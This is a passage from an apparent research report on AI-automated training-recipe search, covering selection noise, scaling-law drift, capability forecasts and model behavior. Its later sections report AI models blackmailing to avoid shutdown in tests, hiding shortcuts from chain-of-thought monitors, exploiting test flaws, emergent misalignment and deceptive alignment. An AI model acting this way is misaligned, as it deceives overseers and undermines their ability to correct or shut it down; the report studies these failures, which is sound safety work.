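| 1% | 0.35% (average of eight runs) | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1% | 3.2% | 0 |

The third row could describe a recipe that people have already tuned well. Few edits make much difference, but the noise is as large as before, so nearly all of the winner's gain is luck. The last row shows that a search among equally good recipes still produces a winner that looks much better. Jain's paper proves that the best recorded score in its loop can never get worse and will eventually reach the best achievable value. The first claim would hold even if no edit had any effect, because the lowest of a growing set of noisy measurements can never rise.

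The last change in Ning's final NanoChat recipe, an adjustable offset for each token's score, is a likely example. It raised the test score from 0.2241 to 0.2244. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer NanoChat models repeatedly and found standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.009 on the same set of tests. The gain of 0.0003 is far too small to distinguish from noise of that size, but the total gain of 0.063 is large enough.

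Repeating the leading runs reduces this skew but doesn't eliminate it. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss over eight runs was below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that submitted 100 recipes whose true average loss was just above the target would still have about a 10% chance of getting at least one accepted. Rerunning the final winner and using only the new runs would give an unbiased estimate of its gain.

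### False and true outliers

A true outlier is a recipe that departs from the trend of earlier recipes, for instance by having a larger scaling exponent. A false outlier only seems to depart from it, because of noise, a bug or an accidental match with the test. Search tends to find both because it ranks candidates by measured gain, which is the sum of true gain and error, and either can put a candidate at the top.

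Selection affects exponents as well as losses. Besiroglu's fit to 240 runs had a standard error of about 0.02 on each exponent. If 100 recipes all had a true exponent of 0.35 and researchers fitted each one that precisely, the highest estimate would be about 0.40. Using that estimate to extrapolate to models a thousand times larger would make the predicted loss due to limited model size about 30% too low. Most searches have far fewer runs for each recipe, so their errors would be larger.

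Pepe's architectures are the best candidates for true outliers. Pepe and colleagues report that one "scales 54% faster" than Llama 3.2. If this meant a 54% higher exponent, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise its compute multiplier by a factor of about 12, far more than any competitive architecture has achieved over such a range. The fastest-scaling designs, labeled C, were not the most accurate ones, labeled D. Picking the best of 14 designs separately on each measure could produce this split, but so could real trade-offs between designs. One larger pair of runs, with a forecast published beforehand, would show whether the advantage grows as claimed.

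Large numbers of winners should also raise suspicion. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, and reported 105 architectures that beat the previous best. Some may be real improvements, but many are probably close variants that share one useful change, and the best one's score is likely to fall the most on retesting.

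The calculation changes if true gains are heavy-tailed, meaning that most edits do almost nothing and a few help a lot. Suppose the chance that a recipe gains more than x percent is x⁻³, for x of at least 1. The best of 1,000 recipes then typically gains about 10%, and the best of 10,000 about 22%. With noise of 1%, nearly all of the winner's measured gain would be real. Under the bell curve, testing ten times as many recipes raises the best true gain only from 3.2% to 3.9%. The chance that a larger search finds a true outlier therefore depends heavily on the distribution of true gains, which nobody has measured well. Ning's results suggest some skew, since one of 200 NanoChat trials supplied over half the gain, but they come from a single search.

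Errors can also be heavy-tailed. An agent might find an edit that exploits a flaw in the test, which can produce a huge gain that persists however many times the run is repeated. Recursive had to remove minor exploits of this kind from the previous best public solution before comparing it with its own. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some models passed the statistical test by abusing the number of samples. A surprisingly large gain is therefore a reason to inspect the code as well as repeat the run.

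### Why short runs miss steep slopes

Noise is not the only source of error, because a gain can be real in the test runs and disappear in larger ones. Meng's group had three language models write a total of 1,200 rules for choosing training documents, and tested them on a 125-million-parameter model. The group then trained larger models on documents chosen by the two winning rules, one selected for low loss and the other for high scores on the 22 standard tests. These are the losses in bits per byte:

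| Parameters | Random documents | Rule selected for loss | Rule selected for test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.7064 |

The rule selected for loss beat random sampling by 0.1% at the scale of the search, 125 million parameters. This advantage was real, since it was several times larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it shrank in larger models and was gone by 897 million parameters. More repetitions at 125 million could not have shown that it would disappear.

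The rule selected for test scores did clearly worse than random sampling on loss at 125 million parameters, but better at 537 million and 897 million. A search based only on loss would have discarded it. At 1.3 billion, the small differences from random sampling are within the noise. The paper emphasizes that both rules beat standard human-designed filters, but those filters did worse than random sampling on loss at every size. The documents came from a collection that people had already filtered, which left little for another filter to remove.

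The loop could also delete a recipe with a better exponent, even with no noise. Suppose recipe A has a compute multiplier of 1.1 at every scale. Recipe B starts at 0.95 but has a 5% higher exponent, so its multiplier grows as G^0.05 when compute increases by a factor of G. A clearly wins in a short test, so the loop would keep A and delete B. But B overtakes A after compute has grown about 19-fold. After ten-million-fold growth, which is roughly the gap between Meng's test model and DeepSeek's full run, B's multiplier is about 2.1.

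Some agents make this bias stronger by stopping runs early. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs on the same optimizer contest, where one agent ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Agents also tested new optimizers without first retuning the learning rate. They dropped Shampoo and SOAP in the first round, probably too soon, since both of the final round's best recipes used SOAP for some of the weights.

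A fixed time limit also biases the search toward fast code and quick initial progress. The optimizer contest counts steps instead, so a method can win even if each step takes much longer. Agents that search under one rule may find real improvements that are useless under the other.

Testing candidates at several sizes reduces these biases. Li and colleagues tested optimizers on progressively larger models and chose the final one, RS-MR, from longer runs. RS-MR was not the best in the short tests, so a search that selected only on those tests would have missed it. This approach still removes recipes that do badly at the smallest size, and rankings can reverse again beyond the largest size tested.

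### Why search may stay near known recipes

The agents learned about machine learning from human papers and code, which may keep their proposals close to existing practice. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, agents needed 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, but they relied on ideas from other contestants' public code. The company traced three variants of Muon from their first appearance in a visible source to their first test. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

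Removing internet access made little difference. In the later experiment, Prime Intellect ran 153 searches without it and found no fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones. Models from different companies therefore don't necessarily explore different recipes, since they were trained on much of the same literature.

Meng's experiment shows a narrower pattern in how language models write selection rules. Each of the three models could write any rule, but GPT-5.5 used small tournaments between documents in 91% of its 200 rules for lowering loss, and the other two used quotas for document types in 87.5% of theirs. All three used document length, repetition and predictability in nearly every rule.

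The tasks also limit what agents can find. The optimizer contest fixes the architecture and data, while Meng's search changes only the data. Under these rules, agents could not have tested most of the changes that might alter a scaling exponent, such as replacing softmax or changing the learner and the statistics of the text together. The lack of radically new recipes is therefore partly a result of the tasks researchers set. Prime Intellect leaves open whether the lack of novelty reflects the contest or a limit of the models.

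A recipe made of familiar parts can still produce unfamiliar behavior. Weight decay is an old technique, but its strength can determine whether a network groks or whether a toy model represents rare features. A search that changes ten ordinary settings at once could leave the range in which people measured a regularity, even if it introduces no new technique.

### Measuring drift

Researchers could measure whether search is moving away from the known laws. Ning's group and Prime Intellect have released detailed logs of their searches, including the edits or code behind each result. Researchers could take the starting recipe and several of the later winners and train each at five or more sizes, with retuned settings, over at least a thousandfold range of compute. For each winner, they would keep the starting recipe's exponents, fit new coefficients to the smaller runs, and predict the loss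 of the largest run. The old exponents would still apply if the prediction errors stayed the same as edits accumulated, whereas a steady rise in the errors would mean the recipes were drifting from the known laws.

The team should do the same for a random sample of valid recipes that the search did not keep. If those also departed from the old law, the agents' edits in general would be causing the drift. If only the recipes the search kept did, selection would be the more likely cause, and fresh runs of those recipes would show whether they really depart from the law.

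The team could check for drift in behavior by applying the equal-loss test suggested for optimizers to the starting recipe and each later winner. If the models from later recipes disagreed more with the starting recipe's model on unfamiliar inputs as edits accumulated, the search would be changing what the models learn, even if all the loss forecasts stayed accurate.

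## Capability forecasts when recipes change

If AI systems keep changing training recipes, forecasters will have to predict what models can do before anyone has settled on their recipes. Most forecasts combine several steps, and a new recipe can make one step unreliable while the others still work.

### The steps in a forecast

To forecast capabilities from compute, a forecaster uses a scaling law to convert compute into pretraining loss and another fitted curve to convert loss into benchmark scores, then judges what those scores imply for real work. The forecaster also assumes a rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast better recipes raise the compute multiplier. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, multiplies training compute by this multiplier to get "effective compute". She does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026),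 a post giving her personal views.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold over a year and the recipe multiplier grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold, and with an exponent of 0.15 the reducible loss falls by 31%. If the recipe multiplier grows ninefold instead, the loss falls by 42% with the same hardware.

| Part of the forecast | Change most likely to upset it |
|---|---|
| Compute to loss | A new architecture, optimizer or data mixture |
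| Loss to benchmark score | A new data mixture, or more reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark score to real work | More training on tasks that resemble the benchmark |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | AI systems doing more of the research |

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from loss, even for a single recipe. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong answer. Suppose more training raises the correct answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.40 but raises one wrong answer's from 0.25 to 0.45. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces much of the difficulty to this dependence on the probabilities of wrong answers.

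### A break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the pretrained models, without reinforcement learning, on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the values by release date. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward.

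Over the nine months from February to November, the old slope implies a fall of about 0.017 and the new slope a fall of about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times the earlier pace, depending on how one fits the trend.

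The break shows that a trend over time failed, but not that a scaling law did, because a plot against release dates combines the effects of larger runs and better recipes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes for the same plot against training compute, which would help separate the two. If the new models lay on the old curve, OpenAI would only have trained with more compute. If they lay below it, the recipe would have improved too, and the shape of the gap would help show whether the coefficient or the exponent had changed.

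Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can say how large an advance the drop represents. Suppose the loss started at 0.90, roughly GPT-4o's level, and the part above its floor falls as a power law in effective compute with an exponent of 0.15. Lowering the loss by 0.117 would then take about 10 times as much effective compute if the floor for this code is 0.5, and about 350 times as much if it is 0.7.

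### Explanations for the break

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts the artifact explanation but is also concerned that the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token, so without a correction the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it could not by itself produce a break in 2026.

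A second explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it had spare compute once it solved the problem. Ordinary human research could then produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep drop. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

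The steeper slope could also reflect faster discovery of better recipes, partly through the use of AI. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly due to AI.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, and comparing it with OpenAI's gives some support to the catching-up explanation. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR says this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Both companies may still have sped up modestly, with OpenAI's delayed progress adding to its speedup.

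The explanations imply different forecasts. If the new slope continues, OpenAI's log-perplexity will fall by another 0.156 in the next year. If the recent drop was a one-time catch-up, the average decline since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide. Knowing each model's training compute and the old recipe's loss at the new scale would help show which explanation is right.

### Capability gains that loss misses

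Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave out much of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used to make this point. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

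| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than o1 and o3, so a forecaster who relied on loss would have ranked the models wrongly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

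In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss started falling much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break then. On December 5 METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as for reasoning at length before answering. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in this skill can raise scores while loss hardly moves, and slower progress could offset the gains from a rapid fall in loss. Techkoll notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

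Kaplan's other objections concern Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to pass certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan argues that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods. Both responses would change recipes and so weaken the relationship between loss and capability that made loss useful.

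Outsiders who base forecasts on compute also often don't know how much compute a model used. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, far below outside estimates. Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. An outsider who overestimates a model's training compute fivefold will underestimate its compute multiplier fivefold. The two errors cancel for that model, but they distort any forecast that assumes different growth rates for compute and algorithms.

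### How much progress depends on scale

Algorithmic progress has no single rate if its size depends on the scale at which researchers measure it. An earlier study estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested major innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations known from other studies added less than another tenfold.

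They then trained LSTMs (an older recurrent design) and transformers at several scales. The transformer had a better scaling exponent, so its advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated this growth and could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many other innovations made little difference to scaling. A forecaster who spreads the total evenly over 11 years gets about 2.5x a year, but that rate largely reflects one unusual change of recipe and the growth in compute that followed it.

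Gains measured at small scale over a later period are much smaller. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a 12.0x gain in compute efficiency on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and newer model recipes gave 3.7x. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year.

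Neither figure is safe to extrapolate to a run with a million times more compute. Patel and Han suggest that larger models may gain less from better data because they have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well, which agrees with the evidence that strict filters lose value with scale. They also argue that many model improvements helped mainly by making very large runs feasible, either by preventing instability or by saving memory. A small test cannot show that benefit. Using the small-scale figures for the largest models would therefore overstate the value of data and understate the value of model design.

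### Scale dependence and an intelligence explosion

Scale-dependent improvements also affect predictions about AI speeding up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a scenario in which AI takes over AI research while the supply of computing hardware stays nearly fixed. In many models of this scenario, progress accelerates if a number r is above 1, where

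r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Historical estimates of the numerator may be too high for this purpose. In the past, developers found an algorithm and then used it to train models with much more compute, which increased the benefit of any improvement that depends on scale. With hardware fixed, that extra benefit would not appear.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company could measure the size of this bias. In the example, the company's 2025 model used 10²⁵ operations, its 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵, and the 2025 recipe would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The apparent efficiency gain is 3.3x. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 recipe using only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed scale is 2.5x.

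Davidson considers the bias small because companies probably compare recipes every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. The arithmetic supports this, since a 10% higher exponent raises the multiplier by only 12% when compute triples. A small bias can still matter near the threshold. In Davidson's example, correcting for the bias lowers growth in efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Companies have not published the measurements needed to tell which side of the threshold they are on.

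### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks looking for signs of such acceleration at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) summarizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

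The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3x to 3x, relative to March 2024 through October 2025. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

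If the estimate is right, recipes must be improving at more than twice their old pace. Cotra points out that compute multipliers are only one part of effective compute, so they have to make up for the part that did not speed up. If recipes used to supply half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, they must now improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra calculates that finding improvements three times as fast takes nine times as much research labor, assuming that labor and experimental compute are equally important and that only labor has increased.

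Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about labor. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labor and the company doubles research compute to match, progress also doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labor supplies 55% of that gain and compute 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% estimate of the share due to AI by 55% reduces it to 44%. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because research compute is budgeted separately from training compute.

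Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic could obtain or reassign that much compute when chips were scarce. The division of credit also depends on whether indirect effects count. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had less reason to expand its experiments, so AI could have caused the whole increase indirectly. A forecast depends more on whether research compute can keep growing with AI labor. If it cannot, further gains in AI labor will speed up progress by less.

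The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company had one speedup of similar size, so Anthropic's could be a late effect of large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a change of recipe raised the rate of improvement once, and there would be no reason to expect AI assistance to keep raising it. The next year should help distinguish the two explanations, because a feedback loop would speed up progress further.

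In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson takes the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A doubling without faster compute growth is evidence against the view that compute strictly limits progress. It doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing and scale-dependent improvements could no longer become more valuable.

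### Which forecasts tolerate a new recipe

The three usual starting points for a forecast fail under different changes of recipe:

| Starting point | Still works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers enlarge a known recipe | The compute multiplier changes |
| Pretraining loss | A new architecture or optimizer learns from similar data | The data changes, or later training adds more of the capability |
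| Measured task performance | Recipes keep improving at the usual pace | The pace changes, or the real work differs from the test tasks |

Compute is the best starting point for forecasting the next run of a known recipe, as Marin's accurate forecast showed, but the worst for a recipe nobody has measured. Measuring a new model's loss removes the uncertainty about its compute multiplier. Forecasts based on task performance remain reliable under the most kinds of recipe change because task performance reflects the finished model, including the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

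Forecasters who extrapolate task performance can reasonably argue that they don't need to know the details of the next recipe change unless it is unusually large. Developers have replaced optimizers, architectures and training stages throughout the period these trends cover, so the trends already include the effects of such changes. The argument is strongest for the many small improvements that arrive every year, because their effects tend to average out.

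Larger recipe changes have altered capability trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. For three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single line fitted to earlier models would have missed both effects. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which limited models to five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

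METR's time horizons show how far off a forecast can be when it misses a change in the growth rate. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update to the data, reports that METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, while more recent models suggested about 3.5 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a similar doubling time of about 3.6 months in November. Over two years, time horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every seven months and about 116-fold if they double every 3.5 months.

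Some of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring task difficulty in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model would therefore pass through that range very quickly. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost in line with the logarithm of human time, so this effect cannot explain rapid doubling at horizons of many hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

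AI-run research challenges the reply more directly than any single new recipe, because it could change how often improvements arrive. If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, two years would bring as much progress as four years on the old trend. A two-year forecast from that trend would be two years behind, even if every new recipe used only familiar parts.

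## Expectations about model behavior when recipes change

A forecaster could predict a new model's abilities correctly and still not know how it will behave. Developers use alignment training to make models act as intended, but they cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as calling generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because more capable models end up in situations increasingly unlike their training.

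Developers expect a model trained with today's recipes to keep much of the character it picked up from human text in pretraining. They also expect alignment training in some situations to improve the model's behavior in others, and the reasoning it writes out before answering to reflect what it is doing. All three expectations hold to some degree in current models, but experiments show that each depends on details of the recipe.

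### Character learned in pretraining

Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one such test, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They think a model falls back on its pretraining when alignment training does not cover a situation. Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories in which AIs behave badly.

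To test this explanation, they trained models further on two kinds of machine-written text. One kind discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The other consisted of stories about AIs behaving well, written without the test scenarios in mind. Training on a large mixture of the two cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the benefits persist, but the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behavior. Training that rewarded finishing a task by any means would have been a harder test.

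The effect of alignment training also depends on the training that came before it. In May 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which models were trained on documents about their intended behavior, after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. A recipe search that changed only the earlier data could therefore change a model's values, even though fine-tuning is the stage meant to set them.

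A recipe further from current practice might leave a model with no familiar character to fall back on. For example, a system could learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning before it had learned much from human text. The experiments on Claude provide little evidence about such a system because they all started from models pretrained in the usual way.

### Alignment training in new situations

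Kutasov and colleagues also compared several kinds of fine-tuning data. The rates below are averages over three tests, which gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, sabotage of research, or framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 29 million | about 3% |
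| More dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example of the second row, the model resisted a temptation very similar to those in the tests, yet this helped only a little. The advice data was less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice, but it worked far better. Small details of the data also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and leaving out this step raised the misbehavior rate from about 1% to 19%.

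Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools. Similar data had been enough for models that mainly chatted, but not for agents that could send emails and run programs. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to some training conversations, behavior on the tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. They warn that developers are rapidly changing the reinforcement learning that builds capabilities, so standard alignment data may not generalize as well as it used to.

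Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the good results for the advice data, which came from trying many datasets and keeping what worked. Current recipes can produce broad generalization, but developers have to search for the right data.

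AI agents can carry out some of that search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in simulated conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results don't show whether the methods would work on a model pretrained in a very different way. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies' base models may respond differently to the methods they developed in their own work.

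### Written reasoning

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps, often with the help of another model, to look for cheating or harmful plans. This works only if the steps show what the model is doing.

A training change can easily break that link. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement.

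Under the penalty, the model could raise its reward either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning. Developers who know this can avoid such penalties, but a recipe search based only on scores might select one because it seems to reduce cheating.

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparisons do not show which part of the recipe caused the change.

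More radical designs would remove the readable text altogether. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and transformers that do hidden computation while producing meaningless filler tokens. An automated researcher that optimizes for efficiency might adopt such methods. Of the three expectations, the one that models will reason in readable text is the most vulnerable to AI-run search, because words are a slow way to pass information from one step to the next, and neither the loss nor test scores reward keeping them.

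### Emergent misalignment and the learning schedule

Some changes to the recipe leave behavior the same. Some of the best evidence for this comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In the original example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

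*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the learning-rate schedule affects how far bad behavior spreads beyond the fine-tuning task. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using a cosine schedule, a cosine schedule with restarts, and three schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They then looked for pairs of runs where one had learned the financial advice at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. A large gap in behavior elsewhere would suggest that the schedules had led to different solutions.

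The largest gap was small, and it shrank roughly as a power law as Zhang and colleagues sampled more answers, as random measurement error would. In most cases, how badly a model behaved depended mainly on its training loss, and models that had learned the bad advice better were more broadly misaligned. Earlier work they cite found that broad misalignment is an easier and more stable solution for training to find than misbehavior confined to one topic. If so, misbehavior spreads beyond the training topic because of an inductive bias that all of these schedules share.

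The evidence for stability covers only small changes to the recipe. The schedule test used one model, one dataset and one fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It did not compare optimizers, architectures or pretraining data. The stock-price study found that networks trained with different optimizers can learn different functions at equal loss, so training loss may predict misalignment less well across larger changes.

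Zhang and colleagues also found traces of pretraining in the misaligned models. On their larger question sets, the average correlation between a question's harmlessness score before any fine-tuning and after it was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores explain only about a tenth of the variation. Fine-tuning on the lowest-rated answers from a chemistry forum caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated answers caused some, so part of the effect may come from the model losing its earlier safety training.

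Changing the model and its training tasks has produced less consistent results. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in all of the researchers' tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models, the models reliably learned to cheat, but broad misalignment appeared only in some models and some runs. The replication differed from the original in too many ways to show which part of the recipe caused the different results.

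### Arguments about deceptive models

One of the main worries about future models is that a model might behave well in training only because it understands that this will help it pursue some other goal later. Behavioral tests cannot easily show whether a model is doing this. Such a model, often called deceptively aligned or a schemer, would have the same training loss as a model that shares its developers' goals. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, as in the example of the two classifiers that fit the same data but disagree about a new point.

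In 2022 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger analyzed the problem under two assumptions about training. Under one of them, high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a model learns things. Suppose a model has a roughly correct goal when it first understands how its training works. It can then immediately improve its score by pretending to have exactly the right goal, and after that, training does little to correct its real one. If the model had learned the right goal before it understood its training, it would have gained nothing by pretending.

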